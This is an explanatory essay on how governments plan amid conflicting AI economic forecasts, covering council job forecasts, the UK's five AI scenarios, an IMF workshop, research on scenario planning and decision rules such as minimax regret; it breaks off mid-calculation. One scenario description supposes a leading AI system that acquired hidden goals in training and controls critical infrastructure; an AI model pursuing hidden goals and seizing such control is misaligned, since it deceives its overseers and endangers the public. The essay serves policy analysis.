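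The objections in Greater Cambridge led the councils to ask for Iceni Projects' *Review of economic data, context and representations* (June 2026). Iceni kept its preferred scenario of 1.3% job growth a year, or 73,200 jobs by 2045. That rate is higher than the baselines from Cambridge Econometrics (0.6%, or about 30,000 jobs), Experian (0.8%) and Oxford Economics (1.1%), so no average of the three could produce it. Iceni defends its figure as realistic because employment grew 1.2% a year from 2001 to 2023.

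Objectors could point to a University of Cambridge database that shows jobs growing 4.9% a year since 2011, compared with 2.3% in the official survey. The consultancy Iceni Projects set the database aside after finding that its job total had risen from just over half of the official count to 72% of it, which suggests that some of the growth came from wider coverage. Iceni called the two records "irreconcilable" for the purposes of the plan.

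The housing ministry had also commissioned Oxford Economics' *Greater Cambridge* (2025), which gives three growth scenarios of 145,000 to 229,000 new jobs by 2050. Iceni excluded these because Oxford Economics had described them as illustrative. That was a sound reason, because the scenarios show what might happen if developers built a given amount of housing and commercial space. They are projections and don't contradict a baseline forecast.

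### Recent plans and what they assume about AI

Buckinghamshire's job forecasts differed more than Cotswold's. For 2024 to 2045, Cambridge Econometrics forecast 19,800 new jobs and Experian 54,700, although the two firms almost agreed on how fast jobs had grown since 2009. Lichfields adjusted neither forecast and calculated how much land each would require.

| Land needed in Buckinghamshire, 2024–45 | Cambridge Econometrics | Experian |
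|---|---|---|
| Offices and research | 24.1 ha | 27.6 ha |
| Light industry | −3.3 ha | 67.3 ha |
| General industry | −17.2 ha | 19.6 ha |
| Warehouses | 45.5 ha | 73.9 ha |
| Total | 49.2 ha | 188.4 ha |

Half of the difference comes from light industry, and Lichfields traces that half mainly to construction jobs, which Experian expects to grow much faster. Knowing this is more useful to a council than a midpoint of 119 hectares, because the council can check the forecasts by asking builders and watching construction employment. In *Part B Development Management Policy* (2025), Buckinghamshire Council used the Lichfields study to set a net target of 45.9 hectares, slightly below the lower forecast.

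In Mid Sussex, a job forecast conflicted with the housing target. Lichfields' *Northern West Sussex Economic Growth Assessment for Mid Sussex* (2026) reports that Experian expected 10,700 new jobs between 2021 and 2040, while the homes in the plan would house enough workers for 18,000 to 21,300. Lichfields preferred the land figure derived from the housing target, up to 30.1 hectares instead of 15.2, because it better matched the plan's strategy and recent building. This keeps the plan consistent, but the higher job figure comes from the housing target, so it isn't independent evidence that the jobs will come.

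AI has only a small part in these plans. Cambridge Econometrics lists automation among its long-term assumptions for Buckinghamshire. According to a guide attached to the Mid Sussex study, AI enters Experian's model through technical progress that reduces the hours of work needed, and the strength of each relationship in the model stays fixed at its historical value. Experian forecasts that British GDP will grow 1.8% a year from 2032 to 2045. For Greater Cambridge, Iceni Projects cited the city's growing cluster of AI companies as one reason to expect more IT jobs. None of these studies gives a separate figure for a future in which AI takes over much office work.

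The two firms' forecasts for Buckinghamshire are closest for offices, at 10,600 and 12,200 new jobs. The AI scenarios of Korinek and colleagues also differ most for offices. The firms' agreement is therefore weak evidence of how AI will affect office jobs, since Experian's model, at least, only extrapolates from past technical progress.

### Adjusting AI forecasts

The Cotswold method depends on an undisputed national forecast. Both firms expected UK employment to grow 9% by 2031, so the reviewers could test an odd local figure against that number. Forecasters of AI's effects disagree about the national figure, so they lack this reference point.

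An official could still go through the inputs one at a time. Setting both exposure figures, Acemoglu's 20% and Aghion and Bunel's 60%, to 40% would change their ten-year productivity gains to 1.3% and 4.6%, and the ratio between them would fall from ten to about three and a half. This would improve both forecasts if the 40% came from a new survey of what AI can do, but if the official chose it because it lies halfway, it would bring the forecasts closer together without adding any information about AI.

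One safeguard is to write down the test for each input before looking at the totals, and to apply it even where forecasters agree. The widely reused 23% share of tasks worth automating would then be checked as closely as the disputed exposure figures. Publishing the original forecasts beside the adjusted ones, as Blaken and Lazarus did, lets readers see how much of the agreement came from the adjustments.

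## How governments use scenarios, and whether it helps

An English council has to put one figure in its plan, so it picks a forecast or adjusts several until they agree. Central governments can also prepare for several futures without choosing between them. In scenario planning, officials describe a few very different futures in detail and work out how their policies would fare in each. Government agencies in the United States and France began using the method in the 1950s for decisions whose effects would last decades (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*). Businesses became interested after the oil company Shell coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. By 1981, 38% of the thousand largest American companies said they used scenario planning.

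### The method, step by step

Officials begin by listing what could affect their policy, then keep the factors that are both important and hard to predict, which planners call critical uncertainties. The number of pensioners in 2035 matters a great deal to a treasury, but demographers can predict it fairly well, so it can be the same in every scenario. The number of office jobs that AI will take over is a critical uncertainty, because it matters as much and nobody can predict it.

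They then choose two or more possible outcomes for each uncertainty and combine them. Two outcomes for each of two uncertainties make four futures, and two for each of five make 32. That is too many to plan for, and some combinations make no sense, such as mass layoffs caused by AI that hardly any firm uses. The officials keep a handful that are internally consistent and write a short history of how each one came about.

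Next, officials test policies against the scenarios. Suppose a government plans to retrain laid-off office workers for other office jobs. The scheme works if AI takes over a few specialised occupations, but fails if AI takes over most office work, because the new jobs disappear as well. Seeing this, officials might add courses in care and construction, or write the law so that a minister can change the list of courses quickly.

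Finally, they choose signs that would show which future is arriving. In this example, trainee vacancies collapsing in law, accountancy and administration at the same time, rather than falling in only one of them, would point to the harsher future.

Readers of the OBR's range for growth in 2027 will normally assume that faster growth brings more jobs and more tax revenue. A scenario can change that relationship, for example by having output grow rapidly while unemployment rises and income tax receipts fall. The range around a growth forecast doesn't show that combination. But most scenarios lack the probabilities that come with a range, so they can't show a treasury how much to spend on preparing for each future.

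### Britain's five AI futures

On 15 June 2026, the UK Government Office for Science published *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of AI futures for every British department to use in planning. The office, headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, produced it with the AI Security Institute and the technology ministry.

The office's 2026 scenarios used the framework of its 2023 set. For the earlier set, the office consulted more than 70 experts, chose five critical uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. The team checked each outcome against every other and discarded combinations whose outcomes could not plausibly occur together. That left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 the office rewrote the evidence and added a sixth uncertainty, job displacement. It had previously counted displacement as part of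 adoption, which confused how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs.

The office scores each future from 1 to 5 on the six uncertainties. A high score for access means that many companies and countries compete to build the best AI and that anyone can afford it.

| | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
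| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

- In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028. AI is a competent assistant that still needs checking, and it displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors.
- In Open Frontier, AI is no more powerful, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones. More firms adopt them and lay people off, and criminals and hostile states use them too.
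- In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker can. Law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks, and unemployment stays stable.
- In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable but firms let it run whole projects. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones.
- In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. The leading system has picked up hidden goals in training and controls critical infrastructure.

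Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are the most useful pair for an economic planner, because AI has the same capability score in both. Augmented Growth is a boom with rising real wages. In Transformation Economy, growth falls because people without jobs spend less and much of the profit goes to American AI companies. The difference comes from how firms use AI and who owns it. This fits the survey by Karger and colleagues, in which economists disagreed far more about the effects of a given level of AI than about how soon it would arrive.

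Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give 15,625 combinations, so any set of five futures will have gaps. One important gap is a future with powerful AI that firms are slow to use. Every future that scores 3 or more for AI capability also scores 4 or 5 for adoption, so a department that worked through all five would not consider this case. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that it could happen, since law, habit and cost might hold firms back, and it is close to what many of the surveyed economists expect.

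### The economics of the five futures

The British scenarios contain few economic figures. The office describes each future mostly by comparison with the past.

| | Pace of adoption | Growth around 2030 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Like electricity in the early 20th century | Modest uplift | Losses in a few junior roles |
| Open Frontier | Like the internet in the early 2000s | Considerable uplift | Large layoffs in exposed sectors |
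| Augmented Growth | Like smartphones in the 2010s | Back to early-2000s rates | Unemployment stable |
| Transformation Economy | Faster than any earlier technology | Reduced | Unemployment at recession levels |
| Take-Off | Faster than any earlier technology | Like the post-war boom | Unemployment above recession levels |

These comparisons help a general reader, but a treasury can't put them into a budget model without choosing the numbers itself. The growth rates they imply are also fairly modest. The fastest in the set for 2030 is that of the post-war boom, when British output grew by roughly 3% a year. In Augmented Growth, the economy could expand by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. By contrast, the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues has American growth of 15.4% in 2030. The office says growth after Take-Off could reach unprecedented levels in the 2030s,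 but gives no figure.

A budget tested against these five futures would therefore face a severe test on unemployment, a mild one on growth, and a financial shock. In both Slow Burn and Open Frontier, a drop in the market value of AI companies in 2028 damages the wider economy. In Slow Burn, credit and business investment shrink and many start-ups collapse, but Britain avoids a recession.

The finance ministry took part in the workshops used to develop the scenarios, and the office says more detailed modelling of productivity and growth is under way. Until that modelling is published, each department has to decide for itself what "considerable" means.

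### What departments do with them

The Government Office for Science recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials pick the future they would like for 2030 and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they run a policy through all five futures and note where it fails, who loses, and which changes would help in more than one. In the third exercise, they add a shock, such as a policy that fails, a trend that stops, or an event that nobody expects. The futures contain no new British policy, so that departments can add their own and see what difference it makes.

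The office also expects each department to write its own version. The health department did this but treated highly capable AI as a certainty, reasoning that the open question for health and care was how Britain would deploy and govern it. The department kept only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios, extended each further into the future, and compared their effects on hospitals, social care, patients, staff and equality. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check whether the results were credible.

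Holding AI capability fixed made the exercise simpler and concentrated it on the hardest cases. It also removed the two futures in which AI still needs regular checking and the market for it crashes. A health service that trained fewer radiologists because it expected AI to read the scans would be in the most trouble in those two futures. A plan that works in the other three is robust only if AI becomes very capable.

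The office reports that departments have used the 2023 scenarios widely and often ask for them. This shows demand for the scenarios, but not what they changed. In its account, the health department describes how it adapted the scenarios but names no policy that it altered afterwards.

### Why the 2023 set had to be replaced

The office finished its first scenarios in 2023 but didn't publish them until April 2025, and replaced them 14 months later because AI had moved too fast. In March 2024, the best AI systems succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. By February 2026, they had the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours. ChatGPT went from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to 800 million in late 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong model trained at a fraction of the usual cost, which ended America's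 uncontested lead.

The revisions mostly raised the lower end. "AI Disappoints" became "Slow Burn" because the office now thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slows. A capability score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026. In the scenario with mass job losses, the office raised the adoption score from 3 to 5, since AI can't displace millions of people if few firms use it. It also merged two scenarios about dangerous AI, which made room for "Augmented Growth" and balanced risks and opportunities better.

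The lower end of the new set may already be too low. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI in 2030 is still poor at producing new insights. Only the more advanced scenarios list mathematics among the fields where AI far outperforms experts. Yet within four months of publication, AI was solving important open problems in mathematics. The office avoided making predictions, but choosing scenarios still requires judging what is plausible, and that judgement can go out of date as quickly as a forecast.

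### The IMF workshop

In December 2025, the IMF held a two-day workshop that used two scenarios, one of them the slow-adoption future missing from the British set. It ran the workshop with a research initiative led by the economist Anton Korinek at the University of Virginia. Experts gave talks on the first day. On the second, about 30 IMF staff and at least 15 outsiders split into six groups of seven or eight, each with two facilitators. Barhoumi and colleagues published the results without attributing comments to individuals.

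Both futures assumed that AI would match human experts within five years, the timeline the heads of leading AI companies give. The organisers knew this was much faster than the median economic forecast, and chose it to prepare for events outside normal experience. The futures differed only in how quickly societies adopt the technology.

| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Uneven, slowed by regulation, licensing rules and public resistance | Fast and nearly everywhere, with few rules |
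| Investment | Investors lose confidence in 2027, and firms that borrowed to build data centres face a reckoning | AI and robots spread through factories, mines and building sites, and robots make more robots |
| Jobs | Young and inexperienced workers suffer most, while licences and unions protect older ones | Widespread losses, and some firms with few or no employees |
| Migration | Displaced workers may move to countries that have not automated their jobs | Rich countries need fewer migrants and may restrict immigration |
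| Public finances | Gradual but persistent pressure | Wage taxes shrink, spending jumps and governments may run out of room to respond |

Participants suggested relying less on taxing wages and more on taxing unusually high profits and individuals' income from capital. They advised against a simple tax on robots, and warned that higher company taxes would replace only part of the lost revenue, because companies can move. They wanted welfare payments that don't depend on having had a job. Under the fastest changes, governments might have to consider a universal basic income.

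For central banks, the main difficulty was judging the state of the economy. If machines do most of the work, low unemployment no longer shows that the economy is close to full capacity. AI could also push prices down by expanding supply or up by raising investment. Participants therefore wanted central banks to rely more on scenarios. They asked bank supervisors to limit borrowing, collect data on loans to AI-related firms, and test whether banks would survive a sharp fall in those firms' value. Other proposals included public AI models for small firms and international agreement on tax.

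Most of these policies came up for both futures, with urgency the main difference. This overlap is useful because a government could start on these policies without knowing how fast firms will adopt AI. But the overlap exists partly because both futures contain the same extremely capable AI. Policies that make sense only if AI becomes that capable, such as rebuilding the welfare system around the decline of paid work, were never tested against a future in which it doesn't. Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that policy should perform well across a wide range of scenarios, but their two scenarios cover a wide range of adoption and only one path for the technology.

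Holding capability fixed was a sensible choice for a one-day workshop because it let the fifty participants spend their time on banks and taxes instead of arguing about when powerful AI will arrive. The results depend on that assumption, so a finance ministry could also test the same policies under Slow Burn.

Like forecasts that share inputs, the British, IMF and Anthropic Institute scenarios are not fully independent, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In parts of all three, profits become more concentrated and office workers lose jobs. Korinek co-organised the IMF workshop, advised on the British set and co-wrote the Anthropic Institute paper. The Windfall Trust helped to write the IMF's scenarios, and someone from the Trust also advised the British team.

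### Scenarios in routine decisions

The Netherlands has used long-term scenarios for decades, and for a more specific purpose. In 2015 the CPB, the government's economic forecasting agency, and its environmental counterpart published a joint set of two, High and Low. Economic growth is about 2% a year in High and 1% in Low, and population also differs. Analysts calculate whether a new road or railway is worth its cost under both scenarios. A project that pays off only in High is a bet on higher growth, and ministers can decide whether to make it.

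The British departments have no rule like the Dutch one, so officials can read the five AI futures and then carry on as before. Copying the Dutch rule would require numbers for each future, which the British set lacks. It would also require a wider range of growth rates than the Dutch use. Testing a railway against growth of 1% or 2% a year covers ordinary uncertainty, but both figures are at the low end of the AI forecasts.

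### Experiments on scenario planning

It is very hard to show that scenario planning leads to better decisions, because a strategy can succeed or fail for many reasons unrelated to the planning. One study found that companies that used scenarios grew faster and earned more, but strong companies may have more time for planning exercises. Researchers have therefore mostly tested whether scenarios change people's judgement. When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature for their 2014 paper, they found only three experiments, all on students.

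Two of the three experiments on scenarios had opposite results for people's confidence in their forecasts. In a 1993 experiment by Paul Schoemaker, business students forecast strategic issues of their choice, such as a profit margin or market share, and gave a range for each. They widened their ranges after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology students forecast matters such as the world population and Chicago's murder rate fifty years ahead, and those who used scenarios became more confident than a control group. The 1996 design was stronger, because Schoemaker had no control group. In the third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, scenarios reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. The students also rated their own decisions as better, but these ratings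 don't show that the decisions improved.

Phadnis and colleagues tested professionals making real choices, in day-long workshops at three American transport bodies that wanted advice on investments for the next thirty years. The participants included company owners, freight executives and government planners. Each answered a questionnaire a few days beforehand, then received one of three or four scenarios at random. They discussed it in a group, judged which investments would be useful or wasteful in that future, and answered the questionnaire again. They then heard the results for all the scenarios and answered the questionnaire a third time.

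Scenario workshops at two organizations barely changed experts' confidence, and so did not noticeably change their overconfidence. At an ocean port, experts judged 15 possible investments, and their average confidence in their answers was 81.1% before the workshop and 81.4% after it. At a state transport department, experts judged 16 investments, and the share of answers they were highly certain about stayed at 46%.

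Between the first and last questionnaires, experts changed 55% of their judgements at the state department and 69% at the port, either in the recommendation or in how sure they were. The agencies needed every expert's advice, so the researchers could not keep a control group. This makes the numbers hard to interpret, because people who fill in the same questionnaire twice in a week will change some answers anyway. The port's questionnaire also offered seven levels of confidence and the state department's only four, which may partly explain why more answers changed at the port.

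The direction of the changes is better evidence. After working with a single scenario, the port experts changed 288 of 404 judgements, and 47% of those changes favoured the investment. The share was 63% for investments that their group had found useful in its scenario and 31% for those it had found wasteful. The test is somewhat circular, because the same people voted on the investments and then answered the questionnaire. Still, it suggests that reading one detailed scenario makes planners more likely to favour whatever suits it. An official who reads only Take-Off before a spending review may arrive at a different budget from a colleague who reads only Slow Burn.

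The scenarios led experts who had been completely certain beforehand to change only about 36% of their answers, roughly half the rate of everyone else.

In the third workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose how to fund 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The options ranged from building specific projects to setting money aside without naming any.

| Funding strategy | Before the workshop | After all scenarios |
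|---|---|---|
| Specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Money set aside (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

This finding is the most useful one for a body facing conflicting AI forecasts, since a flexible plan costs less to change when one of the forecasts turns out to be wrong. The finding is modest, though, and half of the answers still favoured the least flexible option, perhaps because American infrastructure was in poor shape and needed work in any future. The 351 answers came from 27 people, but the statistical tests treated them as independent, which makes the evidence weaker than the count suggests. The questionnaire also described how flexible each option was, so experts who had just spent a day on uncertainty could easily guess which one the organisers might hope for.

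No participant had to live with the consequences of the advice, and nobody has measured how long the effect lasts. These experts also used scenarios only once, unlike Shell, which uses them continually.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose work on prediction gave rise to the superforecasters, found that exploring scenarios can distort experts' judgment. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes exercises in which experts judged the chances of different futures for countries such as Canada before and after exploring those futures in detail. Afterwards they gave more weight to dramatic changes, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The more open-minded experts were the most prone to this.

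Overestimating the odds of each scenario can inflate a budget. Suppose officials read about five futures, only one of which can happen, and find each so convincing that they give it a 30% chance. Those probabilities add up to 150%, so a treasury that funds preparations for each future in line with them spends 50% more than it should. Rescaling each figure to 20% corrects the total, but it leaves a vivid, unlikely future with the same weight as a dull, likely one.

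### Whether to give scenarios probabilities

The Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely each of its five futures is. It argues that planners can calculate risks, but that more data or better calculation will not resolve uncertainty of this kind. The best reason to leave out probabilities, though, is that planners tend to neglect futures rated unlikely. If a report gave Take-Off a 5% chance, a busy department would probably drop it and plan for the most likely future, even though Take-Off would do by far the most damage. Defence ministries plan for a war over Taiwan without waiting for agreement on its probability.

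Forecasters may also never agree. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND, cites a tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured debate. It also cites a 2025 survey about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. A planner who had settled on a middle figure of around 55% would have had little warning of the solution that came in September 2026.

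One argument for giving scenarios probabilities is that money is limited. Suppose that preparing for mass unemployment costs £1 billion and would save £10 billion if mass unemployment came. The preparation is worth its cost if the chance of mass unemployment is above 10%. Officials who refuse to estimate that chance must still decide whether to spend the money, and their decision will imply an estimate that nobody can challenge or check later. Readers of five unranked scenarios may also assume that each is equally likely, whereas the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues thought slow AI progress nearly three times as likely as rapid progress.

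A document can contain predictions even if it leaves out numbers. The same British report that does not rank its futures says AI is expected to become the main source of Britain's continued productivity growth. A reader can't tell whether "expected" means a 60% chance or a 95% chance.

Much of the dispute goes away if planners specify what would receive a probability. The five British futures are stories with dozens of details, and the office says the real future will mix elements of several. The chance that two American firms dominate AI, unemployment reaches recession levels and downloadable models lag by 18 months, all as written, is close to zero, so a probability for such a story has little meaning. But the office also sorts its futures into three paths for AI capability, in which progress slows, continues or takes off. Those paths exclude one another, so forecasters can give them odds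 that add up to 100% and revise the odds every few months, and could leave the stories without probabilities.

A department can't use the economists' probabilities directly for the British scenarios. On the slowest British path, AI in 2030 writes nearly all code and completes software work that takes days. That is well beyond the survey's slow scenario and closer to its moderate one, so the economists' 39% chance of slow progress would be far too high for Slow Burn and Open Frontier, even before correcting for how quickly AI improved in 2026.

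### Forecasts as raw material for scenarios

In their review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single estimate. They focus on artificial general intelligence, defined mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the first drafts, and the four human authors directed the work, checked it and removed errors such as references to papers that didn't exist. The review synthesizes other people's forecasts and does not systematically survey the evidence, so the strength of its recommendations depends on the arguments for them.

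For example, in a 2023 survey cited in the review, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. For the full automation of all jobs, they gave 2116. The average of the two dates, about 2081, answers neither question, but the 69-year gap suggests which scenarios to write. Respondents evidently separated what AI can do from how the economy uses it, though the wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the gap. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a system exists in a laboratory, firms use it widely, and output or employment measurably changes. The IMF's two futures differ at the second stage.

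The stages also call for different responses. A model that could help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, so security policy has to act early. Support for displaced workers can wait for signs in the labour market, but only if the government already has a way to deliver it, because new benefit systems take years to legislate and set up. Even then, support might come too late if AI displaced people very suddenly.

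When RAND ran simulated crises about general AI in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined general AI and how much warning they expected. Scenario writers can prevent some of that confusion by stating what the AI can do and in which year, as the British scenarios do.

Sarma and colleagues also want forecasts that depend on a decision. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of mass unemployment whether a retraining scheme would lower it to 15%, but could if given one forecast with the scheme and one without. Karger and colleagues did something similar when they asked economists how retraining support would change labour force participation.

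The review's advice on monitoring is less settled. It recommends concrete thresholds at which governments should reconsider their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Elsewhere it warns against letting indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues conclude that crossing a threshold should prompt a review of plans, because people will dispute what it means.

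The same history supports the opposite conclusion. If governments ignored those milestones when they were free to choose, they may also postpone a review. Only a response fixed in advance would be hard to avoid. The threshold for software projects would have come up almost immediately, because in April 2026, the month RAND published the review, Epoch AI reported evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take a person weeks.

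## Choosing a policy when the forecasts conflict

Governments have to decide how much to spend on preparing for each possible future, even if they haven't ranked those futures. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where the people involved cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the outcomes that matter. Most decision analysis methods for these situations compare policies across futures instead of settling which forecast is right. Forecasters who disagree sharply about AI sometimes favour the same policy.

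### What each policy costs in each future

Suppose a treasury is considering three responses to job losses from AI. It could make no preparations. It could prepare in stages, by modernising the benefit system now and passing a law that raises payments only if unemployment climbs. Or it could launch a full programme of income support and retraining immediately. The costs below are invented, and include both what the treasury spends and the damage it fails to prevent, in billions of pounds.

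| | Modest future | Substantial future | Extreme future |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Full programme now | 50 | 45 | 60 |

Planning for the average future can go badly wrong. If the three futures are equally likely and displace no workers, one million and two million, the average is one million. That is the substantial future, in which being unprepared costs £40 billion. But being unprepared costs £80 billion on average across the three futures, because displacing the second million workers does far more damage than displacing the first. If staged preparation were not available, an official who looked only at the average future would prepare nothing, because the full programme costs £45 billion in that future. Yet across all three futures the full programme costs only about £52 billion on average.

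Multiplying each cost by its probability and adding the results gives the expected cost, which avoids this mistake. With probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the expected cost of no preparation is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 40 + 0.05 × 200 = 20.

| | Expected cost at 70%, 25%, 5% | Expected cost at 95%, 4%, 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 20.0 | 3.6 |
| Staged preparation | 12.5 | 6.4 |
| Full programme now | 49.3 | 49.9 |

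Staged preparation is cheapest under the first set of probabilities, and no preparation is cheapest under the second. Staged preparation has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of the extreme future is between 4% and 55%, regardless of how the remaining probability is split between the other two futures. Forecasters who put that chance at 5% and 50% should therefore choose the same policy. With these costs, forecasters should focus on whether the chance is above or below 4%.

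A real treasury would find the costs, especially the cost of 200, almost as hard to estimate as the probabilities. It could still vary the costs too and see when the choice changes.

### Choosing without probabilities

A policy's regret is how much worse it turns out than the best policy for the future that occurs. In the extreme future, the best policy costs 60 and preparing nothing costs 200, so preparing nothing has a regret of 140.

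| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 20 | 140 | 140 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Full programme now | 50 | 25 | 0 | 50 |

Under the minimax regret rule, planners choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is staged preparation. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain that public planners like the rule because it needs no probabilities and because its clear procedure helps when a decision will enrich some firms and not others. Planners have proposed it for flood defences, waste management and energy networks.

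A simpler rule is to choose the policy with the lowest worst-case cost, which here would be the full programme, at 60. Anderson and Zachary prefer minimax regret because, when one scenario is disastrous under every policy, the simpler rule can favour a tiny improvement in that scenario over large gains elsewhere. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, with every cost between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 under the worst-case rule and 0.329 under minimax regret. Minimising expected cost with the probabilities known would have given 0.325, so minimax regret did only slightly worse without using them. The gap would be larger if one scenario were much likelier than the other.

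The standard objection is that adding an option nobody wants can change the regret of every other policy. Suppose someone proposes a basic income for every adult starting this year, costing 100 in the modest future, 60 in the substantial one and 10 in the extreme one. The lowest possible cost in the extreme future falls from 60 to 10, so every other policy's regret there rises by 50.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Largest regret |
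|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 20 | 190 | 190 |
| Staged preparation | 5 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Full programme now | 50 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Basic income now | 100 | 40 | 0 | 100 |

A treasury using the rule would now switch from staged preparation to the full programme, although the costs of both are unchanged and it still rejects the basic income. Anderson and Zachary warn that this lets people manipulate the decision. A ministry that wanted the full programme could propose a basic income it never expected to get. An added option can change the choice only if it would be best in at least one future, so officials can concentrate on checking those options. Here that means checking whether a basic income would really hold the cost of the extreme future to 10.

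The rule's result also depends heavily on which scenarios planners include. Anderson and Zachary show that when a planner has a single quantity to choose, such as the size of a reserve fund, at most two scenarios determine the answer. So making the harshest scenario worse can change the answer even when adding ten scenarios between the mildest and the harshest would not. In the original table, the rule would favour the full programme over staged preparation if staged preparation cost more than 110 in the extreme scenario instead of 80. Planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may therefore rely on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

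### The defence of regret and the Bayesian reply

The economist Charles Manski has defended the rule for years. In *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), he responds to the statistician Herman Chernoff, who raised the objection about unwanted options in 1954 and called it very serious without explaining why. Manski argues that breaking the principle behind this objection matters only if it leads to worse outcomes. When the rule selects a single option, no other option on the list is at least as good in every future and better in some. This holds for the full programme, which costs less than staged preparation in the extreme future and less than a basic income in the other two.

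But that is a weak test. At the first set of probabilities, the full programme costs about four times as much as staged preparation. And the treasury would have chosen the full programme even though no set of probabilities makes it the cheapest option once the basic income is on the list. If the extreme future is likely enough for the full programme to cost less than staged preparation, the basic income costs even less.

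Bayesian economists think a decision maker should state probabilities, however rough, and minimise expected loss. Christopher Sims made this case for monetary policy in *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001). He argued that rules built on the worst case can violate the sure-thing principle, under which you should choose policy A before you know whether a recession is coming if you would choose it either way. Someone who breaks that principle can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Sims still found worst-case rules useful as a check, since officials can work out which beliefs a policy implies and discard the policy if those beliefs make no sense.

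Sims also complained that researchers studied minor uncertainties carefully but made dogmatic assumptions about major ones. A budget office would repeat that mistake with AI if it varied productivity growth by a few tenths of a point but assumed full employment in every scenario.

Manski replies that Bayesians have never agreed on which probabilities to use when someone has no credible ones, and that the choice affects the decision. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) uses the term "dueling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. The conflicting growth forecasts of CBO and the US administration fit this description. Manski would treat each credible model as possibly true and choose a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. Manski and two co-authors did this for climate policy, using minimax regret across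 climate models instead of averaging their projections.

A more technical paper, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026), sets out a version of minimax regret that respects the sure-thing principle as new data arrive, which answers part of Sims's objection. But this version guarantees that the choice stays the same only when the added options would never be the best one, so adding the basic income could still change it.

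Regret gives its most practical advice when an authority can split its choice. Suppose a region knows that 45% to 55% of people who take an office course find work, and expects somewhere between 30% and 80% for a new care course. A planner who looked only at the worst case would fund office courses alone. Under Manski's formula for splitting, the care course gets 58% of the places:

share for care = (80 − 45) / [(80 − 45) + (55 − 30)] = 35/60

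If the region splits people between the two courses, it loses at most 15 percentage points compared with putting everyone on the better one. Putting everyone on the care course risks losing 25 points, and putting everyone on the office course risks losing 35. Splitting people also lets the region learn which course works.

For a national treasury, the two schools differ less in their recommendations than in their arguments. In the first cost table, staged preparation is the choice under minimax regret and also for anyone who gives the extreme future a 4% to 55% chance. Adding the basic income makes the two methods disagree, and such a disagreement gives officials good reason to recheck the costs.

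### Searching for the futures in which a plan fails

Robust decision making, a method developed by researchers at RAND, starts from a plan. Analysts simulate the plan under thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the combinations in which it fails, and look for what those have in common. They then change the plan and repeat the search.

A small version needs only arithmetic. Take an American state with five million workers that pays unemployment benefits of $400 a week and can afford $4 billion a year. The yearly cost is:

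5 million × unemployment rate × share of the unemployed who draw benefits × $20,800

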